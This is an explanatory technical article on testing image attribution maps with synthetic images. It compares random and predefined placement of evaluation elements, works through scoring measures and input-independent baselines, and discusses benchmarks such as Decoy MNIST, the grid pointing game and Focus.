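# Random and predefined placement of elements in synthetic images that test attribution maps

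## How the position of an element enters a test of attribution maps

An attribution map is an array that scores each pixel of an image for its importance to a model's output. Researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the image. Many methods produce such maps, and they often disagree on the same image, so researchers test them on synthetic images, where the builder knows which shape, object or patch carries the information. The builder also chooses whether to put that element at a place set in advance or to vary its position at random between images, and this choice determines how high a worthless map can score.

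An attribution map is specific to one model, one image and one output, so an animal classifier has one map for "cat" and another for "dog" on the same photograph. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an image and a class and returns one real number per input value. Colour images have three values per pixel, so getting one score per pixel requires merging three. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests ten ways to merge them, because the literature had not settled on one.

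Six of the methods appear in many of these tests. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the simplest, the input gradient. A pixel's score is the partial derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel, so it is large where a small change in the pixel would change the output a lot. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), accumulates such gradients along the straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the actual image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. The scores then add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the two images. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), passes the output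 score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it in proportion to their contributions.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of a network. It weights each grid of filter responses in that layer by its average gradient, adds the grids, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image. LIME and SHAP need no access to the inside of the model. LIME repeatedly covers parts of the image, fits a simple, transparent model to the outputs and uses the fitted weights as scores. SHAP divides the output among the parts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Its common variant, Kernel SHAP, reuses LIME's procedure and builds the Shapley values into the fit (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2023, *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*).

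### Why natural images give no ground truth

Grading an attribution map requires a correct map to compare it with, and nobody has one for a photograph. An annotator can outline a dog, but the classifier may have relied on something else in the image. Arras and colleagues recall two well-known failures of image classifiers. One missed a cow because it stood on a beach, and another reported a herd of sheep in a green, hilly landscape that had none. A faithful map of the second prediction would highlight the hills, so a test that compares maps with object outlines would mark it wrong.

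Position is also a problem in photographs, because the main object tends to lie near the middle and fill much of the frame. In the pointing game, a popular test, a map succeeds if its highest-scored pixel lies inside the object. Arras and colleagues cite earlier work in which always pointing at the centre of the image already did well.

Another way to test a map is to alter the photograph and watch the model's output. If the pixels that the map ranks highest matter, blanking them should lower the class score quickly. But Gevaert and colleagues note that masking can introduce sharp artificial edges and push the image outside the normal data distribution, where a model may produce arbitrary outputs. They add that the size of this effect is unclear. A drop in the score may therefore come from the blanking itself rather than from the loss of important pixels.

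The builder of a synthetic image knows the outline of every object in it and can make sure that nothing else in the image predicts the answer. In CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark of Arras and colleagues, the objects stand on a plain grey surface that is the same in every image and so carries no information about the task. The test images come from the same generator as the training images and don't have to be altered. The evaluation element is the object, shape, patch or sub-image whose relevance is known by construction, and the ground-truth mask is the set of pixels that a correct map should highlight.

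### Two ground truths

One ground truth in a synthetic dataset is the set of features that determine the label, which the dataset's builder controls. Another is the set of features that the trained model actually uses, which an attribution map is meant to identify. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate the two in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and argue that a good explanation describes how the model reached its output, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. Gevaert and colleagues draw the same distinction between data-centric and model-centric attribution. The results can differ, they explain, because a model can often predict well from only some of the informative features and because an overfitted model uses features that carry no information.

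If a white square on a black background marks class A, the mask covers the whole square, but a network may have learned to respond only to its upper left corner. A map that highlights just this corner is right about the model, although it leaves most of the mask dark. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, derive their masks from the data-generating process. They acknowledge that a model that uses only a subset of the mask counts as equally correct, and that their measures do not fully allow for this.

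The opposite mismatch, where the model uses something outside the mask, is harder to handle. A suppressor variable is a feature that has no statistical association with the label but still helps a model cancel noise in an informative feature. Suppose the first of two pixels has the value $s+n$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class and $n$ is random noise, and the second pixel has the value $n$ alone. A model that subtracts the second pixel from the first recovers $s$ perfectly, and its gradient is $+1$ on the first pixel and $-1$ on the second. Half of that attribution is an error if importance requires a statistical association with the label, since the second pixel predicts nothing on its own, but all of it is correct if importance means that the model uses the pixel. Clark and colleagues hold that a feature is important only if it is statistically associated with the label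 or the builder associated it with the label by construction. Someone who wants to know how the model computes its output has good reason to choose the second definition. Low scores on such data can therefore mean that a method failed, or only that the test and the method rely on different definitions of importance.

Most builders connect the two ground truths by an argument from accuracy. If only the element predicts the label and the model predicts the label well, the model must draw on the element. Clark and colleagues accept a classifier once its test accuracy reaches 80%. The network of Arras and colleagues answers 98.2% of the simplest questions in their benchmark correctly, and they leave its wrong answers out of the main comparison. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not say which pixels of the element the model uses, and it cannot exclude suppressors around the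 element. (A different approach takes the ground truth from the model itself, by removing one part of the object and recording the change in output.)

If the element of class A always appears at the top left and that of class B always at the bottom right, a model can classify the images without recognising either shape, because bright pixels at the top left are enough to identify class A. Absolute position is then a location cue, meaning evidence for a class. An empty corner is also informative, because it shows that the other class is present. For this reason, Clark and colleagues include both places in the mask of every image in the scenarios where each class has its own fixed place.

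### Random and predefined placement

The terms "random" and "predefined" come from *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026), a review of sixteen image benchmarks with a built-in ground truth. The review classifies the benchmarks by several features, including the position of the evaluation elements, which it lists as random in ten benchmarks and predefined in six.

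With random placement, the builder randomly chooses a new position for each element in every image, anywhere the element fits on the canvas. With predefined placement, the builder sets the possible positions in advance. An element may have only one possible position, as in an early design whose 5×5-pixel images always have the informative pixels at the same coordinates. More often, the possible positions are the cells of a mosaic, which is a grid, typically 2×2, with a complete image in each cell.

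A predefined position can still vary from image to image. Each image in BlockMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has a block with a digit and a block with an uninformative pattern, one above the other, and the digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. The review classifies this placement as predefined, which makes sense if the term means that the possible positions are fixed in advance, however one is chosen for each image. The boundary between predefined and random placement is not sharp, though. A generator called seneca-img divides its canvas into a grid of small cells and inserts a pattern, and the review classifies its placement as random. The reviewers give no rule for separating a grid with few cells from one with many.

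For scoring, how often a given pixel lies inside the mask matters more than the label. One can compute this frequency for any of these designs, but it is useful only once the scores are defined.

### Three measures

Write $a_d$ for the score that a map gives to pixel $d$, and $G$ for the ground-truth mask, which contains $K$ pixels. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the mask:

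$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{d \in G} a_d}{\sum_{d} a_d}$$

The scores must be non-negative because positive and negative values could otherwise cancel in the denominator. Arras and colleagues, who introduced this measure and the next one, pool the colour channels in ways that ensure this. Clark and colleagues take absolute values.

Relevance rank accuracy looks only at the order of the scores. Let $T_K$ be the set of the $K$ highest-scored pixels:

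$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|T_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Clark and colleagues use the same quantity, on absolute values, under the name of precision.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, but they can give different results for the same map. Suppose the mask has nine pixels, and a map puts half of its attribution on one stray pixel outside the mask and spreads the other half evenly over the nine. Its mass accuracy is 0.5. The nine highest-scored pixels are the stray one and eight from the mask, so its rank accuracy is 8/9, or about 0.89. Arras and colleagues saw this pattern in their results, where mass accuracy varied more between images than rank accuracy did because a few pixels with very high attribution can dominate it. The reverse happens when the model uses only part of the element. A map that puts nearly all of its attribution on one pixel of the mask and the rest on eight pixels outside it has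 a mass accuracy near 1 and a rank accuracy of 1/9.

Neither measure registers how far off a misplaced score is. The earth mover's distance does. It treats the map and the mask as two piles of earth of equal total weight and asks for the least work that turns one into the other. Normalise both to sum to 1, write $g_j$ for the weight of pixel $j$ in the mask, $\delta_{ij}$ for the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, and $f_{ij}$ for the amount moved from $i$ to $j$:

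$$\text{EMD}(a,g) = \min_{f_{ij} \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,\delta_{ij} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j f_{ij} = a_i, \;\; \sum_i f_{ij} = g_j$$

A perfect map has distance 0. In their 2023 comparison, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a more general form that adds a penalty for unequal totals, which is zero when both totals are 1. Clark and colleagues turn the distance into a score, $1 - \text{EMD}/\delta_{\max}$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between any two pixels. A perfect map then scores 1. Readers who compare tables from different papers need to check which version each paper uses.

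In an image of 8×8 pixels, for example, the largest distance, corner to corner, is $7\sqrt{2}$, or about 9.9 pixels. If the mask is a 3×3 square and a map reproduces it exactly but three columns too far to the right, mass accuracy and rank accuracy are both 0. The earth mover's distance is 3, which gives a score of 0.70 on the scale of Clark and colleagues. With a shift of five columns, this score falls to 0.49, while the other two measures stay at 0. A map that puts everything on the middle pixel of the square has a mass accuracy of 1, but its weight must still be spread over the square, which gives a distance of about 1.07 and a score of 0.89. The earth mover's distance therefore slightly lowers the score of a map that correctly shows a model using a single pixel.

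### The score of a map that ignores the image

The calculations in this part are this reference's own arithmetic and do not come from the papers cited.

An input-independent map is the same for every image and so explains no individual prediction. To find out how well it can score, let $p_d$ be the coverage probability of pixel $d$: the probability, over the images of a benchmark, that $d$ lies inside the ground-truth mask. Let the map $a$ be non-negative and sum to 1. On one image its mass accuracy is the sum of $a_d$ over the pixels in the mask. The map does not change from image to image, so only the mask is random, and the expected score is

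$$E[\text{mass accuracy}] = \sum_d a_d\, p_d \;\le\; \max_d p_d$$

The sum is a weighted average of coverage probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It reaches this limit when all of the map's weight is where the coverage probability is highest.

With one fixed position, every pixel of the mask has $p_d = 1$, and a map that highlights only this position scores 1 whatever the image or model. If one element fills one of $n$ equally likely slots that do not overlap, the coverage probability inside each slot is $1/n$, which is also the best score for a map that ignores the image and model. When two equally frequent classes each have their own fixed position, the best score depends on how the mask is defined. It is 1/2 if the mask covers only the shape that is present, and 1 if the mask always covers both positions, as Clark and colleagues prefer.

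In a random placement, a 3×3 element can appear anywhere within the borders of the 8×8 image, and each position is equally likely. Its top edge can lie in any of six rows and its left edge in any of six columns, which makes 36 positions. The element covers a given corner pixel in only one of these positions, but covers a pixel near the centre in nine. The table gives the number of positions in which the element covers each pixel in the upper left quarter of the image. The other three quarters mirror it.

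| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The coverage probability is therefore 9/36 = 0.25 in the central block of 4×4 pixels and 1/36, about 0.03, in the corners. A map with the same score everywhere has an expected mass accuracy equal to the element's share of the image area, which is 9/64, or about 0.14. A map that puts all its mass in this central block has an expected mass accuracy of 0.25, nearly 1.8 times as much, even if it is the same for every image. Random placement inside the borders therefore still gives higher scores to maps that are biased towards the centre.

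This reward depends on the element's size. For a square of side $s$ in an image of side $N$, the highest coverage probability of any pixel is $(s/(N-s+1))^2$, as long as $s$ is no larger than $N-s+1$. For an 8×8 element in a 64×64 image, this is 0.020, compared with 0.016 for the uniform map, so the bias hardly matters. The bias dominates for larger elements. Once $s$ exceeds about half of $N$, the element covers the central pixels wherever it is placed, and a map of the centre scores 1, as it would with a fixed position.

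| Placement | Best input-independent map | Uniform map |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 element, one fixed position in 8×8 | 1 | 0.14 |
| One relevant cell in a 2×2 mosaic | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3×3 element anywhere in 8×8 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 5×5 element anywhere in 8×8 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 8×8 element anywhere in 64×64 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

The mosaic's cells are predefined, but they fill the whole image. If each cell is equally likely to be the relevant one, every pixel has the same coverage probability and every input-independent map scores 0.25, so a bias towards the centre or any other region cannot raise the score. A free-floating element has this advantage only if the builder lets it wrap around the edges of the image.

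The same holds for rank accuracy, where the expected score of a fixed ranking is the average coverage probability of its top $K$ pixels. In the 8×8 example, this is again 0.25 for a ranking that puts central pixels first. The earth mover's distance, however, favours central pixels even in a mosaic. Suppose an 8×8 image is a 2×2 mosaic with one relevant cell, and a map puts all its weight on a single pixel. Averaged over the four cells, the distance is the mean distance from that pixel to all pixels of the image, which is 3.1 for a pixel next to the centre and 5.5 for one in a corner. On the scale of Clark and colleagues these maps score 0.69 and 0.45, although their expected mass accuracy is identical. A score of 0.69 therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing what an input-independent map would score.

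When the element's position is fixed, a high score is weak evidence that a method responds to the image, because a method that returns much the same map for every input may also find the element. A low score is still informative, because finding an element that never moves is an easy task. A map that is the same for every image can still describe the model correctly. For example, the output of a linear model is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its input gradient is the list of weights, which is identical for every image and contains no information about the individual image.

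Published baselines do not always show how well a map can score from the position of elements alone. Clark and colleagues compare attribution methods with four maps that need no model: two edge filters, random noise and the image itself with its negative values set to zero. On average, noise has about the same mass accuracy as a uniform map. On a benchmark with fixed elements, a map of the probability that an element covers each pixel would score far higher, and anyone with the masks can compute it. The edge filters do not measure the effect of position, because they find a conspicuous shape wherever it lies, and moving it does not lower their score.

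## Classification rules tied to fixed pixels: toy colour images and Decoy MNIST

The strictest predefined placement puts the evidence for the class in the same few pixels of every image. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a dataset of this kind, mainly to control which rule a network learns when the training data allow more than one, rather than to grade attribution maps. They therefore needed images in which they knew every usable rule beforehand. They also built Decoy MNIST, which adds a misleading grey square to images of handwritten digits.

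### The toy colour images

Each toy image has 5×5 pixels in four possible colours, and two rules separate the two classes. In class 1, the four corner pixels have the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In class 2, at least two corners differ in colour, and at least two of the three top-middle pixels share a colour. Every image satisfies both rules or neither, so a network that learns either rule can classify all the images correctly.

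Here is one made-up example of each class. The letters stand for red, green, blue and yellow, with capitals for the pixels that matter.

```
Class 1        Class 2

R G B Y R      Y G B G R
b y g r g      y r b g y
y r r b y      b g g r b
g b y g b      r y b y g
R y g b R      R g y r Y
```

In the class 2 example, the three top-middle pixels are green, blue and green, and the corners are a mix of yellow and red, so the image breaks both rules. The 18 pixels in lower case don't affect the class. The informative pixels lie in the same places in both classes, so their position doesn't reveal the class. If the builder uses the four colours evenly, a red corner is equally common in both classes, so the network can't rely on a single pixel and has to compare pixels with one another.

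The two groups of pixels do not overlap, so the location of the highest scores shows which rule a network learned. High scores in the corners indicate the corner rule, and high scores in the middle of the top row indicate the other rule. If both groups score highly, the network combines the two. High scores among the other 18 pixels mean that the method made an error or the network learned accidental patterns in its training data.

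Ross and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, and examined nine of its predictions. For the input gradient, they marked every component at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one. For LIME, they marked the six strongest features. Both methods highlighted the corners, and the network consistently learned the corner rule when they retrained it from new random weights. In an appendix, they suggest that the three-pixel rule may be harder to learn because three pixels can all differ in 4·3·2 = 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4.

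Scoring these maps requires a mask that marks the ground-truth pixels. In their review, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues name both the four corners and the three top-middle pixels as the ground truth. Those seven pixels determine the label, but a mask of all seven is too wide for a network that uses only the corner rule. If a map for this network wrongly puts all its attribution on the top-middle pixels, its relevance mass accuracy on that mask is 1, the same as for a map that correctly marks the corners. With a mask of the corners alone, the wrong map scores 0 and the correct one still scores 1. Evaluators therefore have to establish which rule the network learned before they choose the mask.

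LIME and the gradient agree, which is some evidence for the corner rule, but both produce the kind of map that a benchmark is supposed to test. A direct check would use images that satisfy one rule and break the other. A corner-rule network would assign an image with matching corners to class 1 whatever the top row contained. The toy dataset has no such images, and Ross and colleagues intervened in the training instead.

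### Pushing the network to the other rule

Their method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. For each training image $n$ and each input value $d$, an annotator sets $A_{nd}$ to 1 if that value should not affect the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. With $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, and $\theta$ for the weights of the network, the loss is

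$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards right answers, the second penalizes the network for being sensitive to the marked inputs, and the third keeps the weights small. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant inputs rather than enlarge those of relevant ones because a relevant input can properly have a small gradient when the image is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be.

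The penalty uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities, although many of the displayed maps show the gradient of the probability itself. These gradients can be very different. For example, if a network with one input $x$ gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(10(x-0.5))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, then at $x=1$ this probability is 99.3% and its gradient is only 0.07, but the gradient of the summed log probabilities is about −9.9. A penalty on the probability's gradient would therefore be very small at this point, even though the network's output depends on $x$.

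In the toy dataset, fixed placement makes annotation easy because the same four corners are irrelevant in every image. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners, the large gradients moved to the top-middle pixels. The switch required about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every small batch of training data included annotated examples. They tracked the switch on 1,000 test images by recording the share of large gradient components in each group of pixels. The two shares almost always added up to 1, and the network mixed the two rules over a wide range of settings.

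Ross and colleagues give no accuracy for the switched network in the text, though they describe both rules as leading to high accuracy on the test set. With both rules blocked, the network did no better than random guessing, but they caution that this result may be misleading because they had to raise the penalty so much. A network that they penalised everywhere except in the corners reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, while an unpenalised network needed almost 10,000. Penalising the corners instead lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough.

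They could also find the second rule without annotations. They trained a network, marked the inputs with the largest gradients, and trained a new network with a penalty on those inputs. The first network used the corners, the second used the top-middle pixels, and the third had noisy maps and low accuracy. This procedure depends on the first network favouring one rule. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a case where it fails because two features can each separate the classes and the first network relies on both. The procedure then marks both features, so the next network has no other rule to find. Training two networks together, with a penalty for similar gradients, recovered the two separate rules.

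None of this fully proves that the switched network ignores the corners. A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in an image, so a network's output could be flat around each training image and still change when a corner goes from red to blue. Decoy MNIST has a stronger check because its test images break one of the rules.

### What a map of fixed pixels cannot reveal

As with any fixed element, a map that is the same for every image can score perfectly on the toy images. One such map is the average of a network's gradient magnitudes over the whole training set. For a corner-rule network, it would correctly highlight the corners, and retraining the network on the other rule would change the map. The toy dataset can therefore test whether a method distinguishes between two networks that give the same answers for different reasons, but not whether the method would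 find the evidence if its position varied between images.

Moving the informative pixels in the test images would not fill this gap. A fully connected network has separate weights for every pixel, and training on fixed positions does not teach it to recognise the same pattern one row lower. If the three top-middle pixels moved down a row, the network would probably fail to use them, and a faithful map should then not highlight them. To test whether a method follows a moving element, the builder has to train a network to recognise that element in different positions.

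### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added 4×4 grey swatches in randomly chosen corners. In the training images, the shade is $255-25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so the swatch is white (255) for a 0 and dark grey (30) for a 9. In the test images, the shade is random and unrelated to the digit.

The original description does not specify how many swatches each image has. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) and *Learning by Self-Explaining* (2023) both describe one swatch per image, placed at random in one of the four corners. Its location again carries no information about the digit. The cue is the swatch's shade, which the network has to detect in whichever corner it appears.

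On ordinary MNIST, the network of Ross and colleagues reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy. On Decoy MNIST, it reached 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test. When they applied the penalty to the swatches, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST. This shows, without any attribution map, that the network no longer relied heavily on the swatches, because their shades were random in the test images. In his thesis, Ross concludes from such results that the penalty changes why the model makes its predictions.

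The unpenalised network's 55% accuracy also shows that it used both the digit and the swatch. If the ten shades are equally common at test, a network that used only the swatch would be right about 10% of the time, while one that used only the digit should reach about 96%. Overall accuracy cannot show whether the digit or the swatch decided a particular prediction.

### Whether the digit is the ground truth

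Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call the digit's shape the ground-truth feature of Decoy MNIST because the swatch's shade becomes random at test time. The shape does determine a test image's label, but it is the wrong standard for grading attribution maps of any network that learned to use the swatch.

Ross and colleagues show a test image of a 7 that their network misclassified as a 3. Both LIME and the input gradient attributed the mistake to the swatch in the corner. Scoring the maps against a mask of the digit would count this attribution as an error, although it identifies the cause of the wrong answer. If a network used only the swatch, a perfect map would have a relevance mass accuracy of 0 on the digit mask, while a map that highlighted only the digit's strokes would score 1.

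The right mask therefore depends on how the network was trained. The digit is a reasonable choice after training on ordinary MNIST, or after training with a penalty that restores the test accuracy. For the unpenalised network, the mask has to be chosen separately for each image. One could give the swatch each of the ten shades in turn, leaving the digit unchanged, and include the swatch in the mask if the prediction changes. Replacing the digit while keeping the swatch would test in the same way whether the digit belongs in the mask.

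A mask that covers only the bright strokes is too narrow, even for a network that uses only the digit. Ross and colleagues noticed that input gradients sometimes highlight dark pixels beside a digit where an added line would turn it into another digit. For example, closing the open left side of a 3 makes it look like an 8. The network is sensitive to those pixels, so a gradient map that marks them is accurate. LIME, which covers larger patches, was better at showing that the body of the digit mattered.

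Decoy MNIST also complicates the label "predefined". The review files the whole paper under predefined positions, but its explanation covers only the toy images. The swatch can appear in any of four corners, so a map that highlights all four equally in every image puts only a quarter of its attribution on the swatch. Picking out the correct corner in image after image is evidence that a method responds to the image, which the toy dataset could not provide. Ross and colleagues do not report how often the map finds the right corner, though their conference slides describe the unpenalised network's gradients as focusing on the swatches. The digit hardly moves, since MNIST centres it, so a fixed blob in the middle of the frame would cover much of it.

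### Later versions with other placements

Researchers still use Decoy MNIST, mostly to test ways of correcting models rather than to evaluate attribution maps. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists the toy colour images as an early example of a dataset with a built-in shortcut, and cites several later versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet with similar additions. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) includes Decoy MNIST among its six test datasets. It describes the original penalty's use of input gradients, which lack robustness, as a weakness, and therefore also tests a version that uses smoothed gradients.

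The name Decoy MNIST now covers several placements. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* puts a swatch in all four corners of every image, so the position is fixed. Its network scored 98.7% without the swatches and 72.5% with them, and feedback on 189 training images brought accuracy back to within 1.7 percentage points of the original. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) instead fills half of the image with the decoy and half with the digit, and swaps the two at random. In this version, a gradient penalty reduced the influence of both the decoy and the digit, probably because it smoothed the network too much.

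The two papers disagree about which placement makes the decoy harder to overcome. The first claims that the original accuracy is harder to recover when the decoy rule has no randomness, while the second claims that random swapping makes the decoy harder to ignore. Comparing their accuracies does not show which is right, because the decoys also differ in size and the papers use different networks and training methods. A fair comparison would change only the position of the decoy.

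## Grids and mosaics with predefined cells

Decoy MNIST and the toy colour images only test networks trained on them. To test a network that already classifies ordinary photographs, several research groups join whole photographs in a grid and use an attribution method to explain one class. The evaluation element is a whole photograph, and its ground-truth mask is the cell that contains it. The builder needs a class label for each photograph but no object outlines. Five of the six predefined designs in the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues are mosaics of this sort, including the two-cell BlockMNIST.

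### The grid pointing game

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, introduced the test that later papers call the grid pointing game. They had designed a convolutional network whose class scores break down into contributions from individual pixels, and wanted to compare the built-in maps of these contributions with the maps that other methods produce for the same network.

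The tester first runs the network on single photographs and keeps the ones with the highest scores for their true class, because nobody can expect a map to find a goldfinch that the network doesn't recognise. The next step is to join $n^2$ of these photographs in an $n \times n$ grid, with no class occurring twice. The tester then feeds the grid to the network, computes the map for one of the classes and measures how much of the positive attribution lies in that class's cell. With $a^+_p$ for the positive attribution of pixel $p$ (negative values count as 0) and $I_c$ for the cell of class $c$, the score is

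$$s_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in I_c} a^+_p}{\sum_{p} a^+_p}$$

This is relevance mass accuracy with the whole cell as the mask. A map that spreads its attribution evenly scores $1/n^2$.

Here is a made-up 3×3 grid with a goldfinch in the middle. The numbers are the positive attribution for "goldfinch" in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre | 4 | 30 | 3 |
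| Bottom | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The total is 50, so the score is 30/50 = 0.60. The chance level is 1/9, or about 0.11.

If the tester explains all nine classes in turn, a map that is the same for every class gets nine scores that add up to 1, so its average in the grid game is exactly 1/9 in every grid. The output of an edge filter, for example, can do well on a single shape against a plain background, but it can't do well here because all the cells contain photographs and only the requested class changes.

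Böhle and colleagues ran the game on 3×3 grids of small photographs from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, using the 500 and 250 images, respectively, with the highest class scores. Their network's built-in maps scored higher than every other method they tried on it. The scores depended on how the network was trained as well as on the attribution method. A training setting that forces the network's filters to match the input more closely improved localisation considerably, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.6% to 93.2%.

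### Focus and its two target cells

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (Arias-Duart et al., 2021) uses 2×2 mosaics in which two photographs show the target class and two show other classes. The Focus score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs. Each photograph is 224×224 pixels, the same size as the training images, so the mosaic is 448×448 pixels.

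The positions of the photographs are random in every Focus mosaic. Two target photographs can occupy the four cells in six ways, and each cell holds a target in three of them. The coverage probability is therefore 1/2 everywhere, and so is the expected score of any input-independent map. Both are 1/4 in a 2×2 grid pointing game with one target cell, so a score of 0.6 is 20% of the way from chance to a perfect score in Focus and 47% of the way in the grid game. Focus also can't detect a map that misses one of the two target photographs, since a map that puts all its attribution on the other one still scores 1.

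Arias-Duart and colleagues chose random positions after testing fixed ones. They applied Grad-CAM to a network that separates cats from dogs and built 2,812 mosaics for each of the six layouts. The scores tended to be higher when the two cats were next to each other, especially in the top row, and slightly higher with both cats on the right than on the left. Part of this is explained by attribution that spills over the border between neighbouring cells, which doesn't lower the score if the neighbour is also a cat. Spillover doesn't explain why the top row did better than the bottom one. With a fixed layout, such a positional bias would have raised or lowered every score. Random positions prevent the bias from favouring the target class on average, although they don't remove it.

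A further check showed that a high Focus score requires a trained network. Grad-CAM's mean Focus was 0.94 on the trained network and 0.49 on a copy with random weights. In three other networks, randomising only the last layer lowered the mean to about 0.5.

The main comparison, from 2021, covers three convolutional architectures and four datasets. The table gives each method's lowest and highest mean Focus over the twelve combinations, or over six for LIME, which was too slow to run on the other six. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over several noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights.

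| Method | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM came first in eight of the twelve combinations. Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that the explanations from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are close to random. Later experiments support the low scores but suggest a different reason, related to the layer at which each method works.

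### Counting negative attribution

Focus discards negative scores, although several methods produce them. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, count them as evidence against the explained class, which belongs on the photographs of other classes. They sort the attribution of a mosaic into four totals, as in the confusion matrix of an ordinary classifier:

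| | Target cells | Other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attribution | true positive, $tp$ | false positive, $fp$ |
| Negative attribution | false negative, $fn$ | true negative, $tn$ |

With magnitudes in all four boxes, the usual measures follow:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp+fp} \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \frac{tp}{tp+fn}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{tn}{tn+fp} \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{tp+tn}{tp+tn+fp+fn}$$

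Precision is the Focus score. Fresz and colleagues add the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity) and two error rates (1 minus sensitivity and 1 minus specificity).

Suppose a map's positive attribution totals 60 on the pair of target cells and 20 on the other pair, and its negative attribution totals −10 on each pair. Its precision is 60/80 = 0.75, its sensitivity 60/70 = 0.86, its specificity 10/30 = 0.33 and its accuracy 70/100 = 0.70. Specificity is low because the other photographs received twice as much support for the target class as evidence against it, which precision alone would not reveal.

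Fresz and colleagues describe 0.5 as the level of random guessing. This is correct for precision and accuracy, but sensitivity and specificity also depend on how much of the attribution is positive. If a map ignores the cells and a share $q$ of its attribution is positive, each pair of cells receives $q/2$ of positive and $(1-q)/2$ of negative attribution. The sensitivity is then $q$ and the specificity $1-q$. Such a map with 95% positive attribution has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.05.

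B-cos networks, which are built to produce their own maps, did well on precision but had a specificity near 0 because their maps contain hardly any negative values. They also tended to highlight the upper left corner of the image, possibly because their design removes the constant terms and the network uses image edges as a substitute. This tendency would have raised their scores if the target had always been at the upper left, but with random positions the corner belongs to a target cell only half of the time.

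Fresz and colleagues tested whether the measures gave sensible results by building mosaics from an easy pair of classes, tabby cats and sports cars, and a hard pair, two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog. They also reused Arias-Duart and colleagues' 10,000 mosaics from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. As expected, precision was much lower for the dogs than for the cats and cars. No method did well on all measures, and on ImageNet the best mean specificity for ResNet50, one of their two networks, was below 0.6. They cautiously recommend layer-wise relevance propagation and SHAP for ImageNet.

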